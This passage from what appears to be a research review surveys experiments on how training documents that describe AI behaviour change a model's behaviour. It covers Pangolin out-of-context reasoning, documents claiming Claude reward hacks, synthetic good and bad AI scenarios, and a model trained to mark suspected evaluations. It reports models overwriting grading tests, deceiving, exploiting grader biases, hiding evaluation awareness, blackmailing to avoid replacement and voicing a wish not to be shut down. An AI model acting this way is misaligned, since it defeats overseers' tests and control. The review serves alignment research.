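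When TechNews had been right about all of the 40, the model gave the TechNews version for 98% of the rest. The figure fell to 92% when TechNews had been right about three quarters of them, and to 60%, not far from an even split, when the two outlets were equally reliable. GPT-3 had evidently learned which outlet was more reliable without being told.

However, this experiment tested only whether the model could recall each chatbot's task, not whether it would carry it out. The researchers' early attempts at a version that required action were inconclusive. The models were much better at stating descriptions than at following them, so a preference for the reliable source might not carry over to behaviour. The experiment also does not show what happens when all the documents are false or explicitly deny the claim they repeat.

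### A description meets a reward

Berglund and colleagues' last experiment is the most relevant to how a description might produce a lasting disposition. They took LLaMA-7B and trained it on descriptions of ten chatbots. A second copy got the same training without the descriptions of Pangolin, a difference of less than a tenth of the data. They then trained both copies by reinforcement learning to write one-sentence film reviews, with prompts that asked in English how Pangolin would respond. The score for a reply *y* was

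R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × German(y).

Here sentiment(y) measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and German(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. Even a scathing German review scores at least 10, while an English one can score at most 1.

The copy that was not trained on text about Pangolin learned to write gushing English reviews. Its average score levelled off at 0.94, close to the maximum for English, and it never found the bonus for German. The copy that was trained on text about Pangolin found the bonus quickly. After 500 training steps, it answered in German 88% of the time and scored 9.16 on average. German accounts for about 8.8 of those points (10 × 0.88), which leaves only about 0.36 for sentiment, so its reviews were mostly no longer positive.

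Both copies had the same scoring rule, but only one exploited it. Reinforcement learning scores only what a model produces, so the large bonus has no effect on a model that almost never answers an English request in German. The descriptions made German a little more likely under Pangolin's name. Once a few German replies had appeared, each scoring at least ten times as much as a good English one, training quickly made them common. The documents' effect was too small to matter much by itself, but it was enough to determine what the model learned from the reward.

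The researchers also tested the model under two other names, Barracuda and Narwhal, which the documents described as answering in French and Spanish respectively. German became more common under both, although the reward training had never used either name. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are crucial for finding the bonus but are "ignored" afterwards. Their appendix supports a weaker conclusion, because German was at least ten times rarer under the other names than under Pangolin's. The model had mostly learned to speak German *as Pangolin*, which is what the documents described. Spanish under Narwhal's name rose slightly, from 0.01% to 0.15% of replies, which the researchers take as weak evidence that the model had also become a little more inclined to follow descriptions in general.

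The scoring rule gives a better reason to think that the behaviour had become independent of the text. The text first led the model to reply in German, but the rule scores only the reply. As long as German kept earning ten points, training would have kept up the habit even if the model had retained nothing about Pangolin. This is a little like Hubin's example of a person who first turned on taps to get a drink and ended up wanting to turn them on for its own sake, though nothing here shows that the model wanted anything. Berglund and colleagues did not try the most direct test, which would be to train the rewarded model on new documents describing Pangolin as an English speaker and see whether it stopped replying in German.

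### Descriptions against examples

In the reward experiment, the description and the reward encouraged the same behavior. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, tested descriptions that conflicted with examples. They trained Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat on sample conversations in which it helped with questions about broken objects but refused questions about medical problems. For example, a reply about a chair began with "Sure", and one about an ear began with "Sorry". For two body parts that never came up in the conversations, each run's training data included 200 differently worded statements that the model should answer questions about them.

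The examples suggest that the model should refuse these questions too, and the descriptions tell it to help. Meinke and Evans measured the effect of the descriptions by comparing the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" in two models, one trained with the descriptions and one without:

effect = log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)]_with − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)]_without.

They did the same in reverse for objects that the descriptions told the model to refuse, counting any shift in the described direction as positive. Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats (natural-log units), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. The effect is real but small. A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise the chance of "Sure" from 1% to about 1.8%. Meinke and Evans overstate the effect when they liken it to a rise from 1% to 3%, which would require about 1.1 nats.

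The model might merely have learned to connect certain words. Meinke and Evans examined this in a second task, in which models wrote short profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the European teachers in the examples were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. The descriptions contradicted this pattern for a few countries that the examples left out, for instance by stating that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The descriptions again shifted the models' predictions, by 0.52 nats in the largest GPT-3 model and 1.46 nats in Llama-2 7B. Those shifts would raise a 20% chance of a female teacher to about 30% and 52%, respectively.

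They then removed the overlapping words by asking about capital cities instead of countries, or by describing a country's large cities and asking about the country. They also replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words like "men" and "women". The effects shrank but mostly remained statistically significant. In the largest GPT-3 model, for example, the effect was 0.31 nats when they asked about cities. Matching words could not explain the remaining effects, so the models had learned, to some extent, what the descriptions meant.

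Model size made little difference. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it shifted by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.31 for the smallest. Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both shifted more than any GPT-3 model. Berglund and colleagues had found a much clearer improvement with size, but in their test the descriptions of Pangolin did not compete with examples. A larger model may be better both at acting on descriptions and at picking up the pattern in examples, in which case the balance between them need not change much.

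### Knowing that a description applies to oneself

A model can learn everything about how a certain AI system behaves without applying it to its own behaviour. It lacks what philosophers call self-locating knowledge, which here means the knowledge that it is the system described. In Berglund and colleagues' example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take daily medication for a severe health problem. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

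Most of the Pangolin experiments do not test for this kind of knowledge. The prompts name Pangolin and ask how it would respond, so a model can succeed as a novelist does when writing a character's dialogue. GPT-3 and LLaMA were base models with no settled identity. Berglund and colleagues write that their models were probably just trying to predict the next token accurately. On that reading, a German reply before any reward comes from an old disposition and a new belief. The model already tended to continue text plausibly, and it had learned what a plausible reply from Pangolin looks like.

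Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to testing self-locating knowledge. They trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots: Albatross, which gives wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl, which uses words beginning with vowels. They then gave it a conversation in which it appeared to have replied in German, and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. This requires the model to infer from its apparent behavior which description fits it.

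The result is less impressive given that the model called itself Pangolin 49% of the time even with no conversation to go on, perhaps because the training had presented the descriptions as its own replies to questions. GPT-4o also failed to identify itself as either of the other chatbots from their behaviour, so the only clue it could use was the German replies, which are very distinctive. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

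In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had read the descriptions averaged 50% such words after four rounds, while a copy that hadn't read them needed all seven. The descriptions made the behaviour easier to learn, as they had for German. But from the second round onwards the model became less likely to call itself Axolotl, even as it behaved more like Axolotl, and by the sixth it did so less often than before the rounds began. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting the earlier documents. If so, this is further evidence that a behaviour can persist after the model forgets the description that helped to start it.

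Documents about a real assistant have an advantage over these made-up cases. Claude's post-training teaches it that it is Claude, so a document about Claude uses a name the model already applies to itself. If a document is about "AI systems" in general, or about a model with a different name, the model has to infer that the document applies to it.

### Where the inference happens

Meinke and Evans raise two possibilities for when the reasoning happens if it does not appear in the text. The model might store the separate facts and combine them when it receives a prompt, or it might draw the conclusion during training and only retrieve it later. The difference would matter to someone trying to undo the behaviour. A model that combines the facts at each prompt should switch to French as soon as it learns that Pangolin now speaks French, while one that has stored the conclusion might keep replying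 in German.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models could combine facts from separate training documents when prompted. The documents described invented people. One might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. Four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when allowed to write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

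The researchers suspected that the model might be storing the facts in the wrong layers. A model processes text one layer after another, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only if an earlier layer has already identified Hay. But the model still failed when they forced the first kind of fact into the earlier layers and the second kind into the later ones. Their best guess is that the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer from the first fact and to respond to "Hay" as a cue from the second, and that its two internal forms of the name do not match. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model can then read it back.

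The models had some success in two other conditions. Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two facts when both had appeared in the same training document. It also correctly answered about 20% of questions that joined an invented fact to a real one from pretraining, such as who created the programming language that an invented person likes best. Both conditions are common in synthetic document fine-tuning, where the documents usually state several related claims together and concern things the model already knows a lot about, such as coding or AI companies. Failures with isolated facts about invented people may therefore understate what such documents can do.

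The ability has also grown a great deal since GPT-3. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, again without letting them write out any steps. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60% of them correctly, and 34% of the three-step questions. Greenblatt had Gemini process the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised its score. Without them, it answered 46% of the two-step questions correctly. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's written reasoning and discarded any answer that came with it, but there is a small chance that hidden reasoning still raised the score.

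These questions concern well-known facts that appeared many times in the models' pretraining data, and answering them is not the same as adopting a described behaviour. But given the trend, the 9% that Berglund and colleagues found for two documents is a poor guide to recent models. Small models still struggle. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a simple two-step question about three people's birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt.

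*Drawing the conclusion during training.* The success with facts from the same document may be an example of this. Balesni and colleagues point out that if Russ and Showing appear in one document, training can link them directly, so the model no longer needs to go through Hay. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that models draw implications from new facts by associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are related. In their experiments on five models, the same process produced correct conclusions when the concepts were causally related and false ones when they were not. This closely resembles how Brandt thought people acquire mistaken desires, when a liking or aversion spreads from one thing to whatever happened to accompany it. A model may also learn associations that the writers of its training documents never meant to teach.

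A third explanation, which involves less reasoning than the other two, is that training adds a nearly constant shift to the model's internal processing. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, after training it on narrow tasks. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios. Afterwards it could describe itself as risky or safe, although no one had used those words about it. The researchers had trained only a small set of added weights, so they could see exactly what these contributed as the model processed text. The contribution pointed in nearly the same direction almost every time, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

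The training had mostly taught the model to add a fixed set of numbers, known as a steering vector, to its internal activity. For the model trained to be safe, this vector corresponded to words like "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues then trained such a vector directly, which worked about as well as the ordinary training, or better, on most of the tasks. They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of caution, which many of its abilities draw on. On their account, training strengthens this representation and so changes the model's choices, its self-descriptions and anything else that depends on it.

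If documents work the same way, a model that reads many descriptions of reckless AI systems might become more reckless without inferring anything about itself. That would look more like a new disposition than an old disposition combined with a new belief. But Wang and colleagues trained their models on examples of choices, mathematical functions and distances between cities, not on documents that describe a model's behaviour, so this is still a conjecture.

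The Pangolin results also fit the simplest version of the idea poorly. A constant shift towards German should produce German under every name, but the rewarded model mostly used German only under the name Pangolin. A vector added only where the word "Pangolin" appears would fit better, and Wang and colleagues used similar vectors for the functions and cities, adding them only at the code name. However, they were surprised to find that a vector added in the same place every time could also make a model behave differently depending on whether a trigger phrase was present. The Pangolin results therefore don't rule out a constant shift, and deciding between the explanations would require a test on models trained only on descriptions.

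## Documents that say how the model behaves

The Pangolin experiments used an invented chatbot with a harmless quirk. Hu and colleagues instead wrote documents about Claude, a real assistant, and a behaviour that its developers try to prevent. They also wrote a second collection describing the opposite behaviour, to test whether a model would shift toward whichever behaviour its documents described.

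### Two accounts of Claude

The pro-hacking documents describe Claude as aiming to maximise its reward above all else and reward hacking whenever it gets the chance. The anti-hacking documents describe Claude as aiming to fulfil the user's intent and never reward hacking. They also state that Anthropic's training environments are completely secure and that doing what the user wants is always the most efficient way to get reward. Both collections use reward hacking and machine learning vocabulary about equally often, so any difference between the trained models should come from the claims rather than the wording.

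The pro-hacking collection is larger, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million, because the researchers added three facts that link the pursuit of reward to reward hacking. The difference in size probably had little effect, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

For the main test, a language model wrote office-style tasks that tempt the tested model to cheat. In one, the tested model has to list possible donors to a political campaign and is told that only the number of donors and their wealth will count, so it can do well by adding people with no apparent interest in donating. The prompt began with sample conversations in which the assistant behaves well, and it included a promise that no overseer would read the model's scratchpad. Another model then judged whether each reply was a hack and whether the scratchpad contained reasoning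 about how to get reward.

The table gives results for the two most capable models, XL and Haiku. XL is the largest in a series of internal models, and Anthropic trained Haiku separately.

| Model and measure | Before the documents | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
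| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Some of the criteria for a hack are vague. In some tasks, for example, overly complex language counts as one, and an honest model might write that way. XL therefore may not have been cheating in all of the 4.7% of replies that counted as hacks before it saw any documents. Changes in the rate are more informative than the rate itself.

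Two smaller models in the series, L and S, were exceptions. The pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in L, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in S, perhaps because 10–15% of that model's replies were already off-topic before the training. The pro-hacking documents did increase reward-seeking reasoning in every model, and the increase was greater in the larger ones.

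The anti-hacking documents also made XL reason about reward more than four times as often as before, yet it hacked less. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning to articles explaining that serving the user is the best way to maximise reward. This is consistent with both collections drawing the model's attention to reward but teaching it different things about how to get it. However, the reasoning appeared in only 2.2% of replies, and these may not be the replies where the model would otherwise have hacked.

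In S, the same increase turned out to be a scoring error, which the researchers found by reading the transcripts. In its scratchpad, the model repeated facts from the documents but did not apply them to the task, so only what it said had changed.

To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct layout of an answer. The pro-hacking model was then more deceptive and more inclined to match its political answers to the user's views. The anti-hacking model flattered users less than the original did. In the Python exercise, the pro-hacking model tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the original and 0.01% for the anti-hacking model. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. It tried more than four times as often as the original, but still rarely, and the code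 had comments that pointed out the flaw.

### What later training removed

Layout training leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged, unlike the post-training companies use for their products. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training. Some learned from sample conversations, and others from reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, harmless and honest replies.

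The most worrying effects mostly disappeared. Test overwriting fell to zero, or to a rate indistinguishable from zero, under every version. The increase in deception also disappeared, except under one form of reinforcement learning, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

Weaker effects remained. The pro-hacking models still hacked slightly more often under every version, though some of these differences may be chance. The anti-hacking models still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after training on conversations. Differences in political flattery remained in most versions, with no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on conversations erased more because its examples come from outside the model. They tested each method separately and expect that a company using both in sequence would remove more of these effects.

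A further experiment suggests that some of what the models learned from the documents persisted after it stopped showing in their behavior. The researchers trained models on conversations that taught only helpfulness, after which all of them, including those trained on pro-hacking documents, seldom reasoned about reward. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks like those in the main test, using a grader that accepted hacks as readily as honest solutions. Every model began to hack more, and the models trained on pro-hacking documents also reasoned about reward far more often than the rest.

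The documents influenced only how these models reasoned, since the other models learned to hack too. In the Pangolin experiment, by contrast, the descriptions determined whether a model found the rewarded behaviour at all. The difference in reasoning could still matter, because a model that hacks while thinking about reward might go on to seek reward in situations where the others would not. Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

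The researchers describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting. Their main reservation is the volume of text on one theme. Training on the documents also made the models less capable, with fewer correct Python functions and lower scores at the end of reinforcement learning. A weaker model might cheat because it can't do the task properly, but that can't fully explain the hacking, since the anti-hacking documents reduced capability similarly, yet hacking went down.

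### Ordinary text about AI

Researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model learns to behave like the dangerous AI described in ordinary text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario about AI escaping human control, has had to respond to criticism that its writing adds to the danger.

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project calls Hu and colleagues' result the clearest example of the effect and gives two reasons to discount it. The documents were far more prominent than any theme in ordinary pretraining, and post-training that addressed behaviour removed most of the effect. It adds that one more story is a tiny part of the text that shapes a model. The first reason is fair, but the second depends on what the post-training rewards. A company that unknowingly rewards hacking may strengthen the behaviour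 the documents introduced.

Tice and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary text more directly. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the material about AI. They trained one model on the usual mixture. For another, they replaced about 9% of the pretraining data to remove nearly all discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents to the usual mixture, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

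The test consisted of 4,174 questions that put the model in the position of an AI assistant with two possible actions. In one, it is designing its successor and can make the new model loyal either to the developer's goals or to its own. The researchers had generated documents to match about two-thirds of the questions, the "article" questions, and none to match the rest, which came from a textbook. These are the rates at which the base models chose the bad action:

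| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time. The model trained on the usual mixture did only slightly better than chance, and the documents about bad behaviour brought it down to chance. Those documents had no effect on the textbook questions. These results are weak evidence that descriptions of bad AI make a model bad. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, and it extended to questions that nobody had written documents for.

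The filtered model is the best evidence on ordinary text, and it somewhat supports the worry. Removing what people have written about AI lowered the rate at which the model chose the bad option by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter also removed favourable and neutral discussion, so the model may not have learned what makes the bad option tempting. The result also concerns writing about AI as a whole, so it is compatible with the AI Futures Project's claim that a single scenario adds almost nothing.

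The documents in this study are closer to demonstrations than Hu and colleagues' documents are. Each describes an AI choosing one of the two actions and explains why it rejected the other. With about 2,800 such documents for every article question, a model could learn which answer is considered good. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measure what a model is inclined to choose, not what it would do.

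Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using sample conversations and preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with the usual mixture. The model that had seen extra bad behaviour now also did better than the one with the usual mixture. They suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. "Self-fulfilling" is a poor description of that case, because the lasting effect was the opposite of what the documents depicted.

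The good examples worked almost as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base training. The post-trained model then chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples had been present throughout. Bad examples, however, produced a lasting increase in bad choices only when they were added late.

### The same documents in a larger model

A company could therefore add such documents cheaply to a model it already has. In March 2026, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI reported trying this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They used the documents from Tice and colleagues' midtraining stage, but almost everything else was different.

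| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model |
| Documents | About 1% of the data, mixed with ordinary text | 340 million tokens, unmixed, after pretraining |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training |
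| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests, with written reasoning first |

After all their training, the three models ranked as expected on the two-option questions. The model given good examples chose well most often, followed by the model given no extra documents and then the model given bad examples. All three chose well much more often than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

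This order did not hold on the other tests. The chat tests included conversations from real ChatGPT traffic that tend to provoke deception, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On most of them, good and bad examples produced similar scores. The good examples improved results on the blackmail scenario, but the bad examples helped more than the good ones on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, on tasks involving secret rule-breaking and impossible coding problems, the averages for all three were statistically indistinguishable.

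These results do not contradict those of Tice and colleagues, who used only the two-option questions, but they suggest that success on those questions is weak evidence of how a model will act in other settings. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is unclear which difference matters most. Safety training, which was missing here, might have erased the effect of the documents or strengthened it.

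On the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as models trained on neither. Korbak and colleagues think the documents may have made AI misbehaviour more salient, so that the model learned good conduct more efficiently in later training. If so, these models weren't adopting the behaviour the documents described. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the two collections pushed Haiku and XL in opposite directions.

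One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues wrote about Claude, while these documents describe fictional systems with names such as Astra and Quill. A footnote by the AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worries more about texts that name a specific model, because a later model might identify with that model. Researchers could easily test this with two versions of the same documents, one naming a fictional system and the other naming the model itself. Comparing the existing experiments can't settle the question, because OpenAI's models had also been through much more training by the time they were tested.

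### A behaviour with no purpose

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 90 million tokens of documents about a fictional company, Guild AI. The documents describe Guild AI's X100 models, which put the section sign, §, in their answers whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. This marker is neither useful to a model nor familiar from its pretraining data, whereas reward hacking and seeking power might be useful for other reasons and already appear throughout that data.

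The original model used the sign in fewer than 1% of its answers on every test. After training on the documents, it could use the sign when it took a prompt to be a test, and it deliberated at length about whether to do so. When the prompt identified it as an X100 model, about 56% of its reasoning traces mentioned the sign.

The researchers wanted a model that would use the marker without discussing it, so they trained it further on edited versions of its own answers. This also rewarded the marker on tests and penalised it in ordinary conversation. The final rates therefore reflect the documents and the later training together:

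| Prompt | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real conversations (WildChat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added instruction | 90.8% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| "You are X100" | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| X100, under evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| X100, not under evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The last two rows show that use of the marker depends on what the model believes about its situation as well as on the form of the question. A description can evidently give a model a disposition that operates only when the model holds a certain belief. But in a set of simulated workplace scenarios, unlike anything in the later training, the model used the marker only 0.4% of the time, even when the prompt stated that it was under evaluation.

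The name X100 made less difference than the belief, and the model still marked nine in ten of the exam questions when X100 wasn't mentioned. It may have come to apply the description to itself, but its later training included examples without the X100 prompt, which could have produced the same result. The reasoning of the model trained only on documents is better evidence of how the description first took effect, and it was often about what an X100 model is supposed to do.

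### Playing a character or drawing a conclusion

Marks and colleagues explain such results with their persona selection model, in which the system predicts what the Assistant will do next. Post-training conversations and statements in documents both provide evidence about that character. A model trained on many articles about Claude gaming its tests will assign a higher probability to Claude gaming a test it is given, and will write accordingly. This explanation does not assume that the documents give the underlying system any wants. The section sign is easy to explain this way, since a character can have a pointless habit.

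The explanation also implies that a text's effect depends on which character the model takes the Assistant to be. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who worked on the reward-hacking study, has warned that the problem could become far worse once models see themselves as superhuman AIs, because existing writing about such AIs is much darker.

Alternatively, the model may draw a conclusion about its own goals and then act on it. After reading that Claude aims to maximise reward, it would identify itself as Claude and look for ways to get reward. Some of the scratchpads are consistent with this. When asked for a social media plan, one of Hu and colleagues' pro-hacking models wrote, "My goals are to maximize the given reward function of likes, shares, and comments".

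*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that models trained on first-person claims to be conscious expressed sadness about being shut down and a desire for autonomy, neither of which the training text mentioned. The models might have inferred these wishes from what they had learned about themselves. But conscious machines in fiction often fear being switched off, so a model predicting such a character would express the same wishes. The models also stayed cooperative on practical tasks, so the training may have changed only what they said.

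It is hard to tell whether a model wants reward or is predicting a character who wants it, because a good prediction would produce the same behavior. Marks and colleagues attribute goals to the Assistant much as a reader attributes goals to Hamlet. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to find cases where the character's described conduct, its described goals and the rest of the system would each lead to different behavior.

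One such case would be a task in which hacking plainly loses reward. A model that has only learned that Claude always hacks should still hack, while a model that has concluded that it wants reward should stop. The pro-hacking collection can't provide this test on its own, because its articles describe hacking as always the most efficient way to get reward.

Another approach is to vary how closely the character resembles the model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, none involving an AI. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model did the same in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

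These stories demonstrate the behaviour, so they don't test the effect of description alone. They do show that a model need not take a character to be itself to pick up its behaviour. In further experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, but this preference reversed when a prompt made the assistant dismissive. The researchers think their findings may conflict with the persona selection model, since writing a story about a saboteur is not much evidence that the writer is one. The general idea that models predict characters could still be right if the model learns how characters of a certain kind behave and the Assistant is close enough to that kind.

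Documents can also change behaviour without describing a character for the model to play. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of another Qwen model on matched sets of articles about people who use AI assistants. In one set the users mostly want to help others, and in another they mostly want to exploit them. The researchers then gave each model $10 and let it send some to another player, who would receive triple the amount and could return part of it. The model trained on articles about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person whose record showed ten exploitative exchanges, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

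Distrust of people explains that difference better than a general reluctance to pay, and it looks like an old disposition acting on a new belief. But the same model also scored higher on measures of manipulative and callous traits, and in a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource, it planned to mislead the others in every run. Either its character had changed, or it was preparing for the treatment it expected. An Olmo model trained on the same articles about exploitative users showed a smaller difference, sending $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to the device.

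The most useful test may be one that Marks and colleagues have already tried on an ordinary assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to toss a coin. Heads would lead to a harmless probability problem, and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Claude's preferences had somehow affected text that was supposed to be the user's. If a model trained on the pro-hacking documents also favoured the coin result that led to a task with an easily fooled grader, that would be hard to explain as a prediction of how Claude behaves.

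## Documents that say what the grader rewards

A student who wants good marks hears that her new examiner likes long essays, so she writes longer ones. She still wants good marks and has not come to love length for its own sake. If she hears next term that the examiner now prefers short essays, she will write shorter ones.

A language model that reads about its grader might change in the same way. Hu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it does, because their articles described Claude's conduct and its rewards together. Two other studies used documents about the grader. One used documents that described dozens of absurd biases in reward models, and the other gave two copies of a model opposite accounts of what the grader rewards.

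### A new disposition or a new belief

Suppose a model begins to use list comprehensions in its Python code after reading that its grader rewards them. A single reply doesn't show whether it is pleasing the grader or has acquired a separate disposition to write comprehensions. The difference shows only when something else changes:

| What changes | Old disposition to please the grader, new belief | New disposition to write comprehensions |
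| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learns that the grader now rewards the opposite | It switches | It carries on |
| The model learns of another thing the grader rewards | It does that too | No effect |
| A model with no interest in its grader reads the same documents | No effect | It starts writing comprehensions |
| The model is sure that nobody is grading | It stops | It carries on |

A change that fits the middle column is no evidence of a new intrinsic desire, because the model is using the comprehensions as a means to something else. Fitting the last column doesn't prove such a desire either, since a model could write comprehensions purely out of habit. A behaviour can also move from one column to the other, as the habit of turning on taps did.

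### Fifty invented biases

Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their documents cite an invented Oxford study, which supposedly found that reward models give higher scores to replies with certain pointless or harmful features. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and Python variables named in a style that Python programmers avoid, and they give lower scores to health advice that sends the user to a doctor. The researchers report 52 biases, but the 46 that later training rewarded and the 5 that they held back add up to 51.

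After training on the documents, the model knew about the biases and would discuss them under persistent questioning, but it exploited them less readily. To get replies that did exploit them, the researchers sampled six replies to each of a large set of ordinary chat requests. For four of the six, they told the model its goal was to maximise the reward model's score and wrote the opening lines of its private plan, which mentioned the Oxford study. For the other two they did neither, and the model exploited the biases less.

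Another model then scored each reply *y*:

r(y) = the number of biases that y had an opportunity to use and did use.

The researchers paired the two highest-scoring replies to each request with the two lowest-scoring ones, then used preference tuning to make the model more likely to produce the high-scoring replies. They left out every example in which one of the five held-out biases appeared or could have appeared.

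To test the result, the researchers wrote 100 questions for each of ten biases, only five of which the tuning had rewarded. They chose questions where the bias would be plainly out of place, such as a request for an authentic hummus recipe, to which a biased reply would add chocolate, and a request for home remedies from someone who has been vomiting blood for two days.

Preference tuning made the model exploit both the 46 rewarded biases and the five held-back ones more. The five had never been rewarded, so the model must have learned about them from the documents. The tuning had evidently taught it something more general than 46 separate habits, perhaps to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

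Llama first learned from the documents what the grader rewards. A written instruction then gave it the aim of scoring well, and preference tuning trained it to behave the same way without the instruction. Llama therefore acquired a new disposition to exploit the grader. The documents were not the main source of that disposition, but they determined which behaviours it would produce.

It is hard to tell how much the documents alone changed the model's behavior. The model must have shown the held-out habits sometimes before any preference tuning, because a different kind of training, described below, made them less frequent. But an ordinary model will also sometimes write a needless decimal or fail to mention a doctor, so these habits don't show that the documents had given the model a disposition to please anyone.

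### Why imitation taught less

In the other kind of training, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the high-scoring replies from the same pairs. The model learned the rewarded habits, but it showed the held-back ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone.

The researchers offer an explanation based more on their filter than on imitation. They used a model to find and remove examples where a held-back bias could have appeared, and it may have missed some. Suppose one held-back bias was adding chocolate to recipes, and a recipe without chocolate slipped through. A model that learns to reproduce the whole reply also learns to leave the chocolate out. Preference tuning works from the difference between two replies, so if neither recipe contains chocolate, its absence doesn't affect what the model learns.

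If that is right, imitation taught exceptions to the general habit rather than failing to teach the habit itself. That makes the result weaker evidence about the two methods than it looks, and a cleaner filter might narrow the gap between them.

The invented biases were also an easy case for the documents, since Llama had no earlier belief about whether reward models favour chocolate. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that documents could influence what a model learned from later training when the association was new. But they failed to break an existing association between reward hacking and broader misconduct, even though the model described reward hacking more favourably.

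### How general the disposition was

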